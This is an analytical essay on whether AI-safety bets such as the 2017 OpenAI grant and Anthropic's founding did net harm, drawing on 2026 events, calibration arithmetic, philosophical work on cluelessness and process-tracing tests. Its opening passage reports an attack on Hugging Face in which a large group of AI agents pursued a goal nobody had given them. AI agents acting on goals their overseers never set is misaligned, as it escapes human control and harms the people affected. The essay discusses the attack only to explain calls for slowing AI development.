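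In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

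A critic can read the essay as a late admission that the race Anthropic joined is dangerous. A defender can say that governments and rivals listened because Anthropic was at the frontier, and would have ignored the same essay from a small research group. Commercial motives are possible too. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch.

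In the same essay, Amodei says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. This partly defends Anthropic's early years, because losing time would have done little harm when nobody could use it well. But it makes more recent acceleration look worse, because if Anthropic's lead in 2026 caused OpenAI or Google to hurry, it used up time that Amodei himself considers precious.

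OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is the best single piece of evidence that Anthropic can raise a rival's standards, because it came quickly and concerned the same unusual measure. However, OpenAI was also under pressure after the Hugging Face attack and might have accepted outside evaluators anyway. By November Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators, according to Amodei, but thezvi reports that the companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If so, OpenAI has raised its standards by less than its announcement suggests.

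Anthropic went further on 30 November, putting off the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that it also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities to safety work and set a 14-day wait before using a new model to research the capabilities of the next one. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay.

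Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knew the original date and only the company decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, in October, as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading. Its share price rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

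A genuine six-week delay would have been more likely from a company that takes safety seriously than from one that doesn't. But as with Claude in 2022, it reduces the risk below what it would have been without Anthropic only if others follow. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). They had probably been working on it before Amodei's essay appeared, and limits on future systems are not a matching delay.

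Amodei also wants Congress to require some of these measures. Under his proposals, a regulator could block the release of a model that was too dangerous, and companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a model build its own successor without human involvement. In 2024 Anthropic opposed parts of a Californian safety bill, SB 1047, that would have let the state penalise companies before any harm occurred. Anthropic gave the amended bill lukewarm support, but the governor vetoed it.

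Defenders can say that Anthropic changed its mind as it learned more, since in 2024 it had argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices well enough to write them into law. Critics can say that it helped to weaken a law when one might have passed, and now favours rules that would slow its competitors as much as itself. Both explanations fit the change of position. The proposal alone has not reduced any risk, but if Congress passes such a law and Anthropic's support proves important, the benefit could outweigh years of modest acceleration.

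The events of 2026 should change opinions of Anthropic's promises more than opinions of its effect. The dropped pledge made its commitments less believable, but the later delay suggests that it will still make some sacrifices for safety. OpenAI's partial response on evaluators slightly favours the defenders. None of this measures how much Anthropic has sped up the race, so whether its net effect is good or bad remains uncertain.

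### What backers could have known in 2021

The pressure to make money was foreseeable. Several founders had written the research showing how models improve with more computing power and data, and they left OpenAI when they did because they expected costs to keep rising. A company trying to stay near the frontier would need billions of dollars from investors who wanted a return. OpenAI had already created a for-profit arm and taken Microsoft's money for much the same reason. By November 2026, Anthropic had gone public and raised $81.3 billion in what UA.News calls the largest stock-market listing in history.

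That does not make the expected effect of backing Anthropic negative. If venture capitalists would have funded the company anyway, a safety-minded investor could reasonably hope to gain some influence, and money for safety research, without speeding up AI development much. The case against endorsing the company was stronger than the case against investing in it, because an endorsement was harder to replace than money and the founders had a record of scaling quickly.

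The backers could also have asked for more in writing. If some of them invested because they believed that Anthropic would not advance the frontier, that condition was worth putting in a contract that defined the frontier and named someone outside the company to judge whether Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic might have refused, and the backers would then have learned in 2021 how firm its intention was.

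## How likely is today's verdict to be overturned?

Events since Anthropic's founding have given both its critics and its defenders new evidence. Later events may change the verdict on any bet, so pointing this out is an argument only if it comes with an estimate of how large the change is likely to be.

### How far an estimate might move

A forecaster is well calibrated if things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. A well-calibrated critic's estimate of a bet's effect should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by their probabilities. If the critic expects next year's evidence to make the bet look worse, they already have a reason to lower the estimate today.

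A bet judged net-negative today may later be judged net-positive. Suppose a critic estimates a bet's effect at −1, in any unit of benefit, and future revisions to that estimate follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero. The estimate ends above zero only if the revisions add more than 1. The chance of this depends on their standard deviation, which measures their typical size.

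| Standard deviation of revisions | Chance that the estimate ends above zero |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 4 | 40% |

The argument that history may vindicate the bet deserves serious weight if the standard deviation is 2, and almost none if it is 0.5. In this model, the chance of the verdict being overturned stays below half even with very large revisions, so a negative verdict is still the better guess.

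A negative verdict can be more likely than not to be reversed if a small upward revision is more likely than a large downward one. Suppose a rival company's archives have a 60% chance of showing that it was only weeks behind, which would raise the estimate to +1, and a 40% chance of showing that it had no interest in the technology, which would lower it to −4. The average is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1, so the critic is right to say −1 today, even though the sign will probably change when the archives open.

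A critic can also be unsure of a verdict without expecting to revise it, because the evidence needed to correct it may never appear. If the critic's uncertainty about the true effect has a standard deviation of 3, there is a 37% chance that the bet did good. But if hardly any useful evidence will ever appear, revisions to the critic's estimate might have a standard deviation of only 0.5, and the verdict then has a 2% chance of changing.

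A small change in one estimate can reverse a close verdict, as the rough figures for the OpenAI grant show. At the upper end, acceleration added 0.045 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, while the board seat removed 0.04. If Karnofsky had a one-in-forty chance of changing an important decision, instead of one in fifty, the seat would have removed 0.05 points and the grant would have reduced the risk. Someone who thinks the harm was ten times the benefit has much less reason to expect a reversal.

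These calculations describe how a careful estimate should behave. The experiments on hindsight suggest that people's actual opinions probably follow outcomes more closely than the evidence warrants. A forecast that people will think better of Anthropic in 2030 therefore doesn't imply that they will have good reason to.

### What could move it

New documents can change an estimate a lot because much of the relevant evidence is private. Board minutes would strengthen the case for the grant if they showed that Karnofsky's reported objections to a for-profit OpenAI changed the plan, and weaken it if they showed that the board ignored him. Readers should discount documents that a company chooses to publish, because it is likely to choose flattering ones.

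Much also depends on which companies and laws turn out to matter. If a company with no ties to the AI safety field builds the most dangerous systems, Anthropic's own caution will have mattered little, and Anthropic's effect will depend mainly on whether it made that company hurry or behave better. A law that Anthropic helped to pass could matter more than its caution or its influence on that company.

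A verdict can also change because people's values change. Someone who comes to care more about early cures for disease may stop calling a research programme net-negative without learning anything new about its effects. The rule about known directions doesn't apply to such changes, because people can foresee that a later generation will have different values without having any reason to adopt those values now.

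Whether a catastrophe happens would, by itself, be weak evidence about whether a bet was harmful. Suppose the risk would have been 10% without the bet, and that the bet either raised it to 11% or lowered it to 9%, with equal probability. If a catastrophe follows, the probability that the bet was harmful rises from 50% to 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.09) = 55%. If none follows, it falls to 0.89 / (0.89 + 0.91), or about 49.4%. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody would be left to make the first revision, so the only revision anyone could make would be very slightly in the bet's favour.

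The details of an ending, such as whose system failed and which safety methods it used, could be more informative, but they would still describe only the world in which people made the bet.

### Unknown effects that cancel

Some philosophers think that ignorance of long-run effects undermines verdicts of this kind altogether. James Lenman raised the problem in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), as an objection to judging actions by their consequences. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), he argues that many actions affect which people are born, that the consequences of such actions spread too widely for anyone to trace, and that the foreseeable consequences are a tiny fraction of the total.

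*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) recounts a priest's report about his predecessor, Johann Kühberger. Kühberger had told him that, as a boy, he saved another boy from drowning in the Danube, and that the other boy was Adolf Hitler. If the story is true, this good deed made the horrors of the Nazi state possible.

*Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) shows that the actual unknown good and bad effects of an action do not generally cancel out. Suppose an action has a foreseeable benefit of 5 units and 10,000 independent unforeseen effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The total of the unforeseen effects averages zero but has a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100. Its size, whether positive or negative, will usually be much greater than the benefit, so the chance that the action does good overall is only about 52%.

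The expected values do cancel. Helping an old lady across the road might lead, through a chain of chance meetings, to the birth of a future dictator. But so might leaving her on the pavement, and each story in which helping leads to disaster is matched by an equally plausible one in which not helping does. Greaves concludes that these possibilities add nothing to the difference in expected value, so helping is still worth +5. She calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

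Greaves's argument relies on giving possibilities equal probabilities when there is no more reason to believe one than another. That principle contradicts itself if applied carelessly. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a 50% chance, while dividing them into ten colours gives it 10%. Greaves replies that some restricted version must still be right, since nobody would give up the principle for a coin they know nothing about. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction between harmless and troubling cases and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she thinks.

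### Unknown effects that don't

Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons to expect one option to have much better long-run effects, reasons to expect the same of the other, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. The nets save children's lives but also affect population size. Mogensen cites studies in which lower child mortality reduces births enough to offset the lives saved, and others in which it does not. A larger population might strain the environment or produce more inventions. These arguments differ in kind, so nobody can assume that they balance.

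AI safety bets involve both kinds of ignorance. The 2017 grant must have changed who met whom in San Francisco, and perhaps who was later born. A critic can ignore those changes because there is no reason to think they made a catastrophe more likely rather than less.

The disputed effects closely fit Greaves's description of complex cluelessness. The loss of time for safety research is a reason to think the bets did harm, while the overhang argument is a reason to think they did good. Each argument predicts a systematic effect and depends on a different theory.

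Friederich (2025) argues in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* that serious attempts to shape the distant future are especially prone to backfire because their effects are inherently hard to predict. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) cite several of his examples in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. Research on new pathogens meant to prevent pandemics could help somebody make a biological weapon, and publicity about catastrophic risks could draw the attention of people who want to cause harm. Critics of AI safety similarly say that its warnings inspired people to found AI companies.

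But the label does not fit every part of the dispute. Habryka and Christiano initially disagreed widely about how much investment ChatGPT had caused, but moved closer after comparing their assumptions about the total. Greaves also points out that ordinary decisions, such as whether to go to war, have children or give up caffeine, have the same structure. Most people make these decisions by judgement, without feeling paralysed. Either they are too relaxed about them, or judgement can still be useful when there are strong arguments on both sides.

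### Using a range of probabilities

One way to remove cluelessness is to settle on a precise probability anyway, which gives the expected effect a definite sign. Greaves allows that this may be correct. Mogensen thinks it overstates how much people know, because the evidence often gives no reason to prefer 30% over 40%.

Both explore imprecise probabilities, in which a person holds a set of probability estimates that the evidence permits. One option is clearly better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every estimate in the set. Under what philosophers call the maximality rule, an option is permissible unless some other option is better on every estimate.

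Kollin and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a donation that saves a child from malaria, worth 10 units, and one that grants a sick child's wish, worth 1. Future generations lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30% after the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% after the malaria donation, because of its possible effect on population. The wish therefore has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 6 units, and the malaria donation has one between −60 and 15. Neither donation is better at every probability in that range, so the maximality rule permits both.

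For an AI safety bet, the same approach gives a range of effects and supports a verdict only if the whole range lies on one side of zero. The chance of a reversal also becomes a range. If the evidence permits any estimate from −3 to +1, and revisions have a standard deviation of 2, the chance of ending above zero is anywhere from 7% to 69%.

Researchers also disagree about how wide the range should be. According to Kollin and colleagues, Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill don't think any reasonable set of estimates includes one in which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues call this confidence unjustified, partly because people know there are relevant possibilities they haven't thought of. Greaves and MacAskill's claim is about efforts to reduce AI risk in general. It could be true even if a particular grant had backfired, so it wouldn't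 settle any of the three cases.

Mogensen is also sceptical. He writes that there is no good evidence that projects to protect the long-term future, including work on AI, achieve their ultimate aims, and no prospect of getting any.

### Setting aside what nobody can weigh

Kollin and colleagues propose that people "bracket", or set aside, the effects they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. In the donation example, people would ignore the effects on future generations, compare 10 units with 1, and choose the malaria donation.

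Kollin and colleagues describe two ways of bracketing. Bottom-up bracketing means setting aside each individual for whom it is unclear which option is better, which can lead to a bad choice. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit and gives 10 to either Ben or Cal, while option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever man A would have left out. Nobody knows which man each option would favour, so bottom-up bracketing excludes both and favours A for Ann's sake, even though B always produces 20 units in total and A only 11. Top-down bracketing means finding the largest groups for which one option is clearly better or the two are equally good. Here that group is all three people, so the method favours B, and they prefer it for this reason.

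Bracketing is a method for choosing between actions, and it would give odd results if used to judge the AI safety bets. Suppose a bet produced 2 units of benefit for people using chatbots this year and affected future generations by anywhere from −50 to +30 units. Bracketing sets aside the uncertain effect on future generations, which leaves +2. That might be a sensible basis for a decision, but it does not show that a bet meant to prevent a catastrophe made catastrophe less likely.

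AI risk would still matter if we counted only people alive today, since a catastrophe within a few years would kill them. But if we can't tell whether a bet raised or lowered that risk, bracketing sets that effect aside as well. A commenter on *Bracketing cluelessness*, a forum post about the proposal, adds that unfamiliar mechanisms can leave people clueless about nearer effects too. The same discussion suggests that, with the far future set aside, work on AI risk would struggle to compete with the best animal welfare projects.

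Other replies focus on reliable ways to act. *Clues for Consequentialists* argues that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even when nobody can predict the outcome of any one action. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, defend simple decision rules. A reviewer could similarly assess a funder's general policy, such as attaching conditions to large grants, instead of the outcome of one grant. There are too few comparable AI bets to show statistically which policies work, but experience with other kinds of grant may help.

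The debate remains unresolved. The philosopher Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the researchers behind the bracketing proposal, argues that the evidence about the future is too poor to show which actions do more good overall. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, which invited responses to his argument, calls the implications severe and says nobody has yet produced a definitive critique.

### Does cluelessness let everyone off?

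If nobody can tell whether a bet did more good than harm, calling it "net-positive" is as unjustified as calling it "net-negative". A defender of Anthropic cannot answer critics by appealing to cluelessness and then cite the company's good effect on the world as a reason to support it. If the bet's long-run effects were impossible to weigh, the people who made it also need to explain why they were confident enough to spend millions of dollars on it.

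Complex cluelessness threatens a verdict on all of a bet's effects for all time, but it doesn't make every verdict empty. We can still find out whether OpenAI hired more people or whether a company kept its promises. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum reply to Lenman with the same title as his paper, also denies that unseen high stakes undermine ordinary judgements about expected value. That is convincing for effects that cancel in expectation, but less so where there are real reasons on both sides.

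Funders and companies can also be held accountable even if the verdict is uncertain, because much of accountability does not depend on the net effect. A reviewer can still examine how a funder reached its decision, as courts do with company directors. People can criticize Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause whether or not the company has made the world safer.

If a funder's total effect on extinction risk is unknowable, nobody can fairly hold the funder accountable for raising that risk or reward it for lowering it. People who expect never to face that judgement may take less care. That is a reason to examine their decisions more closely, but it doesn't justify claiming to know the effect.

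### Verdicts with a period and a measure

Critics and defenders can avoid much of this difficulty by saying which effect they are judging and over what period. "RLHF was net-negative" covers all of RLHF's consequences, including future ones. Evidence could support or refute a narrower claim, such as "By the end of 2023, RLHF had brought the first popular chatbot forward by at least six months."

The choice of period can change the answer even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a training programme speeds up AI and does 3 units of harm in its first two years. From the fourth year onwards, its graduates produce safety research worth 1 unit of benefit a year.

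| Years since the programme began | Total effect so far |
|---|---|
| 2 | −3 |
| 5 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 |
| 10 | +4 |

A critic who called the programme harmful after two years was right about those two years, and the later research does not overturn that verdict. A defender who calls it beneficial after ten years is judging a longer period. The two would disagree only if one of them claimed that their verdict covered all of the programme's future effects.

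The period for judging a bet is easy to choose unfairly. A critic could stop counting after two years and a defender could insist on ten, each knowing which verdict that would produce. Reporting several periods makes this harder, as does fixing them when the bet is made. The bet's aims can also help set the period. Open Philanthropy paid OpenAI over three years but reasoned about the next 20, so the partnership could be judged early, while a defender might ask to wait until 2037 to judge the grant's effect on powerful AI. A defender who asks for that delay shouldn't call the grant a success before then.

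The choice of measure can also make a verdict misleading. A bet might have increased the number of safety researchers by 2025 and still raised the risk, if their work made dangerous systems easier to sell. Critics and defenders would therefore learn less than they usually want to know from a verdict based only on that number.

In return, later events are less likely to overturn it. Suppose a critic claims that the board seat changed no major decision at OpenAI while Karnofsky held it, from 2017 to 2021. Minutes or testimony might prove the critic wrong, but nothing OpenAI does in 2030 can change what its board decided in those years.

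## What evidence would justify calling a sign reversal?

Stating a measure and a period makes a verdict easier to test, but a critic who calls a bet a sign reversal needs more than one such verdict. The critic has to show four things:

1. Records made at the time show that people expected the bet to reduce risk and had good grounds.
2. The bet caused specific harms, and the critic can trace how.
3. Those harms are larger than the bet's benefits in every plausible version of the world without it.
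4. The result holds for the values and the period that the critic has stated.

The old records come first because a reviewer will find it harder to read them fairly after months of documenting harm. The remaining steps are in this order because a reviewer has to identify harms before weighing them. A defender can always imagine a world in which things went worse, so an alternative should count as "plausible" only if a record or well-supported principle makes it credible.

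A critic who can show only part of this can still make a weaker claim.

| What the critic can show | Label it supports |
|---|---|
| Harm followed the bet, but by no traceable route | Bad outcome, cause unknown |
| The bet caused harm, but its benefits were larger in every plausible counterfactual | Harmful side effect |
| The bet caused harm, and the balance depends on which plausible counterfactual is right | Sign unknown |
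| The bet did net harm, and nobody had good grounds to expect otherwise | Net-negative, but not a sign reversal |
| The bet did net harm, but only on some values or over some periods | Net-negative on those values or over those periods |

How a harm should be labeled depends on the size of the bet's benefits. Suppose a critic traces between 4 and 9 units of harm to a bet. If the benefits were between 1 and 3 units, the net effect was between −8 and −1, and the bet did net harm. If they were between 3 and 6 units, the net effect was between −6 and +2, and its sign is unknown. If they were between 10 and 12 units, the net effect was between +1 and +8, and the harm was a side effect, though it can still be serious enough to justify designing the next bet differently.

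### Four tests for a causal claim

A critic who traces a harm to a bet is making a causal claim about a single case. Political scientists test such claims by process tracing, which Bennett compares to detective work in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*. The investigator lists the possible explanations, works out what traces each would have left, and looks for them. This often means asking who would have told what to whom, and when, if an explanation were true.

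According to TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, Stephen Van Evera distinguished four kinds of test in 1997. They differ in how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The table applies them, with illustrative probabilities, to an invented claim that a grant led an AI laboratory to train its next model sooner. The last two columns show how confident someone who starts at 50% should be after finding the evidence, and after looking properly and not finding it.

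| Test | Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | If found | If not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The laboratory hired more engineers the following year | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | It ordered the chips for the model after learning of the grant | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | A manager's email from the time says that training can start early because of the grant | 20% | 5% | 80% | 46% |
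| Doubly decisive | Full accounts show that it could not have afforded the training that year without the grant | 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |

Straw-in-the-wind evidence changes confidence only slightly. A claim must pass a hoop test to remain credible, but many false claims also pass. Smoking-gun evidence, such as a murder suspect being found with a recently fired weapon, strongly supports a claim. Its absence doesn't clear a suspect, because most murderers are never caught that way. Doubly decisive evidence settles the matter almost completely either way, but BetterEvaluation, a website for people who evaluate programmes, warns that it is rarely available.

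Early accounts treated some of these results as final, so a claim that failed a hoop test was rejected for good. In *Process Tracing with Bayes*, Bennett (2014) withdrew his own earlier wording to that effect, because evidence may be missing or wrong and a better explanation may turn up. In the example, the laboratory might have ordered its chips early because it was confident of getting the grant. Mahoney, another political scientist, adds that hoop and smoking-gun tests become straw-in-the-wind tests when there is much doubt about them.

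How much a test should change someone's confidence in a claim also depends on how confident they were beforehand. Bennett applies the table's smoking-gun probabilities to a claim that begins at 40%. Finding the evidence raises it to 73%, while failing to find it lowers it only to 36%. Humphreys and Jacobs, in the supplement to their article *Mixing Methods*, note that even a failed hoop test should barely change the view of someone with very strong prior grounds. A critic who was 99% sure that the grant sped up the laboratory, and then learned that the laboratory had ordered the chips first, should still be 91% sure. Two people can therefore read a document correctly and still disagree, and each has to defend their prior confidence as well as their reading.

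Bennett's arithmetic is also a check on overconfidence. Moving from 40% to 95% confidence in a claim requires evidence just over 28 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A person who was unsure about RLHF in 2022 and is nearly certain now should be able to say what that evidence was.

### Adding up the evidence

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is its chance if the claim is true divided by its chance if the claim is false. Independent pieces of evidence combine by multiplication:

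new odds = old odds × first ratio × second ratio × third ratio

Suppose a critic starts at even odds on whether the grant sped up the laboratory, then finds three pieces of evidence. A news report that training began ahead of schedule has a likelihood ratio of 3. A former employee's blog post with the same account has a ratio of 2. A budget showing that the laboratory already had plenty of cash has a ratio of 1/2, so it counts against the claim. The new odds are 1 × 3 × 2 × 1/2 = 3 to 1, or 75%.

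If the former employee was also the reporter's source, the report and the blog post are one piece of evidence, so only the first counts. The odds are then 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 to 1, or 60%. It is easy to double-count evidence about AI safety, where a few people's recollections circulate through many posts and books.

Weak evidence can add up if it is independent. Five independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would take even odds to about 7.6 to 1, or 88%. Evidence that seems to fit a claim can also count against it. If a hiring spree had a 60% chance of happening if the grant was important, but an 80% chance if a rich investor was paying for everything anyway, then learning of the spree should make the grant look less important.

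That comparison assumes that only one explanation can be right. In 2019, Collier added a note to the article that set out the four tests (Collier 2011), stressing that rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive. For example, a grant and an investor may both have sped up a laboratory. The critic then has to compare four possibilities (the grant alone, the investor alone, both or neither) and look for evidence that distinguishes them.

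Failing to find evidence counts against a claim only if the search would probably have found it were the claim true. TASO repeats the example of feeling for change in a pocket, where finding nothing is strong evidence that there is none. A web search for proof that Karnofsky changed a decision at OpenAI doesn't cover the company's private minutes, where the proof would be.

All these ratios are judgements, and people will disagree about them. Bennett concludes that using explicit numbers in process tracing shows "promise, but not yet proof" of improving causal inference. He recommends doing so only for the few strongest pieces of evidence, partly so that critics and defenders can see exactly where they differ.

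### Which evidence is worth most

Evidence is generally stronger if people produced it before they knew the outcome and had no reason to slant it. Internal documents from the time best meet that standard, and sworn testimony meets it somewhat less well. Both can show what people expected and how one decision led to another. Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit produced 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses, along with hundreds of exhibits. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that witnesses discussed Brockman's private journal, texts and emails.

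But lawyers choose exhibits to win a particular case, and this one was about promises to Musk. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the jury didn't weigh the evidence on those promises. Witnesses were also recalling conversations from up to a decade earlier. And organisations keep some kinds of document and discard others, so their archives can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive.

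Rivals' plans from before the event are the best evidence on replaceability. A Google schedule from October 2022 with a launch date for a public chatbot would be better evidence of ChatGPT's effect than anything Google wrote after ChatGPT launched. But companies plan many products that they never release, and they often run late. If a company usually takes twice as long as it plans, a launch scheduled for six months away supports an estimate of a year.

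Sudden shocks let researchers compare the periods before and after them. When Musk withheld his money in late 2017, OpenAI lost a major donor because of a quarrel over control, regardless of how its research was going. Its hiring and computing records from the months before and after would help show how much one donor's money affected its pace, which is also the main uncertainty about Open Philanthropy's money. The comparison would mislead if something else changed at the same time, or if OpenAI had seen the quarrel coming and cut its spending early. Bennett therefore advises tracing the steps between the shock and the result as well as comparing the two periods.

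Experts can estimate quantities that no archive records, such as how much a month's delay lowers the risk of catastrophe. They should write their estimates down separately before discussing them. Even then, people in a small field have read the same arguments and tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten estimates is only about as reliable as the average of two independent ones.

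Participants' retrospectives rank last because the participants know the outcome and have reputations to protect. Some have also signed agreements that restrict what they can say, as Christiano did when he left OpenAI. In *What just happened?*, Ngo gives Christiano some credit for writing about RLHF at all but finds his arguments very defensive. He says most of the others who shaped the field, including Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, have published nothing comparable.

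Retrospectives are most useful for facts that other people can check and for admissions against the author's interest. Christiano's statement that his methods needed models about 100 times as large as he had estimated is convincing partly because it weakens his own case. Such an admission can be better evidence than a memo written to impress a board, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

### How the OpenAI grant scores

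The 2017 grant meets the first requirement despite gaps in the record. Open Philanthropy clearly expected the grant to reduce risk and said so before anyone knew the outcome. It wrote that Karnofsky would encourage alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. It also had reasonable grounds for its expectation, including advice from other laboratories and safety organisations. However, the record leaves out acceleration, and the grant's investigator reviewed the page but did not write it.

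The harms have been identified but only partly traced to the grant. The money probably let OpenAI do more research, and the endorsement probably attracted people. One critic compares frontier research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model that impresses investors. On those figures, the roughly $135 million that OpenAI's non-profit raised would give it a 74% chance of at least one success, compared with 65% without the grant. If other donors had replaced three quarters of the grant, the grant would have added only about two percentage points. A defender replied that investors will often fund a laboratory that reaches smaller milestones, so it could survive without one big success.

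This route is plausible, but nobody has produced conclusive evidence for it, such as an email in which someone credits the grant with a particular model or hire. The absence of such evidence from the trial exhibits would prove little, because neither side had much reason to look for it.

The case fails on the comparison with the world without the grant. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, reviewed messages from around 2016 and talked to Karnofsky. He concluded that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm sooner. He saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would not have started up. He is defending how he spent his own money, but others could check the messages he relied on.

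Trial testimony makes his account more credible. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that the founders were already considering a for-profit subsidiary in 2017 and discussed letting Musk appoint four of its 12 directors. If having less money would have sent them to investors sooner, the grant may have delayed some of the commercial pressure that critics blame on it. But an earlier fundraising round could also have been smaller, which would have slowed OpenAI down.

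The benefits are just as uncertain. Moskovitz says Karnofsky made room on the board for safety and governance concerns, but admits it is hard to show what difference one director made. Someone else recalls hearing that the seat led to positive changes covered by a confidentiality agreement, but this secondhand claim is impossible to check. The lack of a visible success is weak evidence against the grant, since Open Philanthropy said at the time that it was willing to pay a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large effect.

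On the rough figures given earlier, the grant's net effect ranges from a 0.025-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe to a 0.005-point increase. That range includes zero even if we accept the guesses behind it, so "sign unknown" is the right label, with acceleration as a probable but unmeasured harm. Until the range is entirely on one side of zero, it makes no sense to ask whether a negative result would hold under other values or over other periods.

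Open Philanthropy may hold the most useful missing evidence. It planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one when the three-year grant ended, and the first question it listed was whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities. Any review completed on schedule predates ChatGPT, so later events could not have influenced it. A 2020 review that identified decisions the board seat had changed would be strong evidence of a benefit, and one that found none would strengthen the critics' case.

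### Making later judgements fairer

Ngo wants people who make complicated decisions to publicly state their cruxes, the beliefs that would change the decision if they turned out to be false. He thinks they should then either admit when events have disproved a crux or say openly that they now rely on a different one. He prefers statements by individuals because nobody in particular has to answer for a group's statement. Ngo argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention for Anthropic not to advance capabilities, employees and supporters could have responded properly when the company began to do so.

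A useful record would also give the odds of success and of harm, the most likely alternative, and a date for checking the outcome. Christiano did part of this when he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in 2026. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* gives his reasons and his estimates of the overall risk, but does not estimate how much his seat might lower it. A reviewer in 2029 will therefore know how dangerous he thought the situation was, but not how much he expected to reduce the risk.

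People can also choose in advance what they will count as signs of success. Bennett thinks this gives programme evaluators an advantage over social scientists, who usually have to gather evidence after the events. He warns that managers will manipulate measures they know about, so the best measures are those that nobody can meet without doing the real work. For example, a company can increase its number of safety researchers by changing job titles, but it would find it harder to fake a safety committee's decision to stop a profitable release. OpenAI's committee, on which Christiano now sits, can stop a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to an agreement with California's attorney general that a commenter quotes beneath Christiano's statement.

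Reviewers who don't know the outcome would avoid the bias that warnings and instructions have failed to remove. It is too late to arrange such a review for OpenAI, but a funder could ask outsiders to assess each large grant within a month of making it and then seal their report. It could also give them old files on obscure grants, with the names removed and successes mixed in with failures. The reviewers wouldn't learn what the outcome could reveal about facts missing from the file, so someone should compare their verdict with the outcome afterwards.

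Funders should review successes for a similar reason. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, 30 were careless and 12 of those turned out well. A funder that investigated only its failures would miss those 12, which are 40% of its careless decisions. Reviewing every grant would cost too much, but a random sample would include some of the careless ones that turned out well.

Engineers at Google and elsewhere write blameless post-mortems, a practice that began in healthcare and aviation. They assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, and look for what in the system allowed the failure. People who don't fear punishment are more willing to say what they know. In the debate over the OpenAI grant, one participant argued for this approach because an investigation would need the cooperation of the people who made the grant. The participant also thought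 that removing leaders after every mistake would leave a treacherous field permanently run by beginners.

Another participant replied that a post-mortem works when a manager can order one, and asked who could order one from the leaders of the field's main funder. A post-mortem also requires the reviewer to start by assuming that everyone acted sensibly, and a reviewer who assumes that can't discover that they were rationalising, as Ngo complains. A post-mortem would be more suitable for a disagreement about what the board seat achieved than for an accusation of dishonesty.

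The evidence for these practices is thin. Google credits its post-mortems with fewer outages, but it is judging its own methods. Software failures also happen often enough to learn from, whereas AI safety grants do not. Bennett cites research in which training in Bayesian reasoning improved forecasts, and other work in which considering alternative explanations reduced bias, but neither involved judging past grants. Hiding the outcome from reviewers has the firmest basis, since they can't be influenced by something they don't know, though they may guess it.

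### Does so high a standard protect people who did harm?

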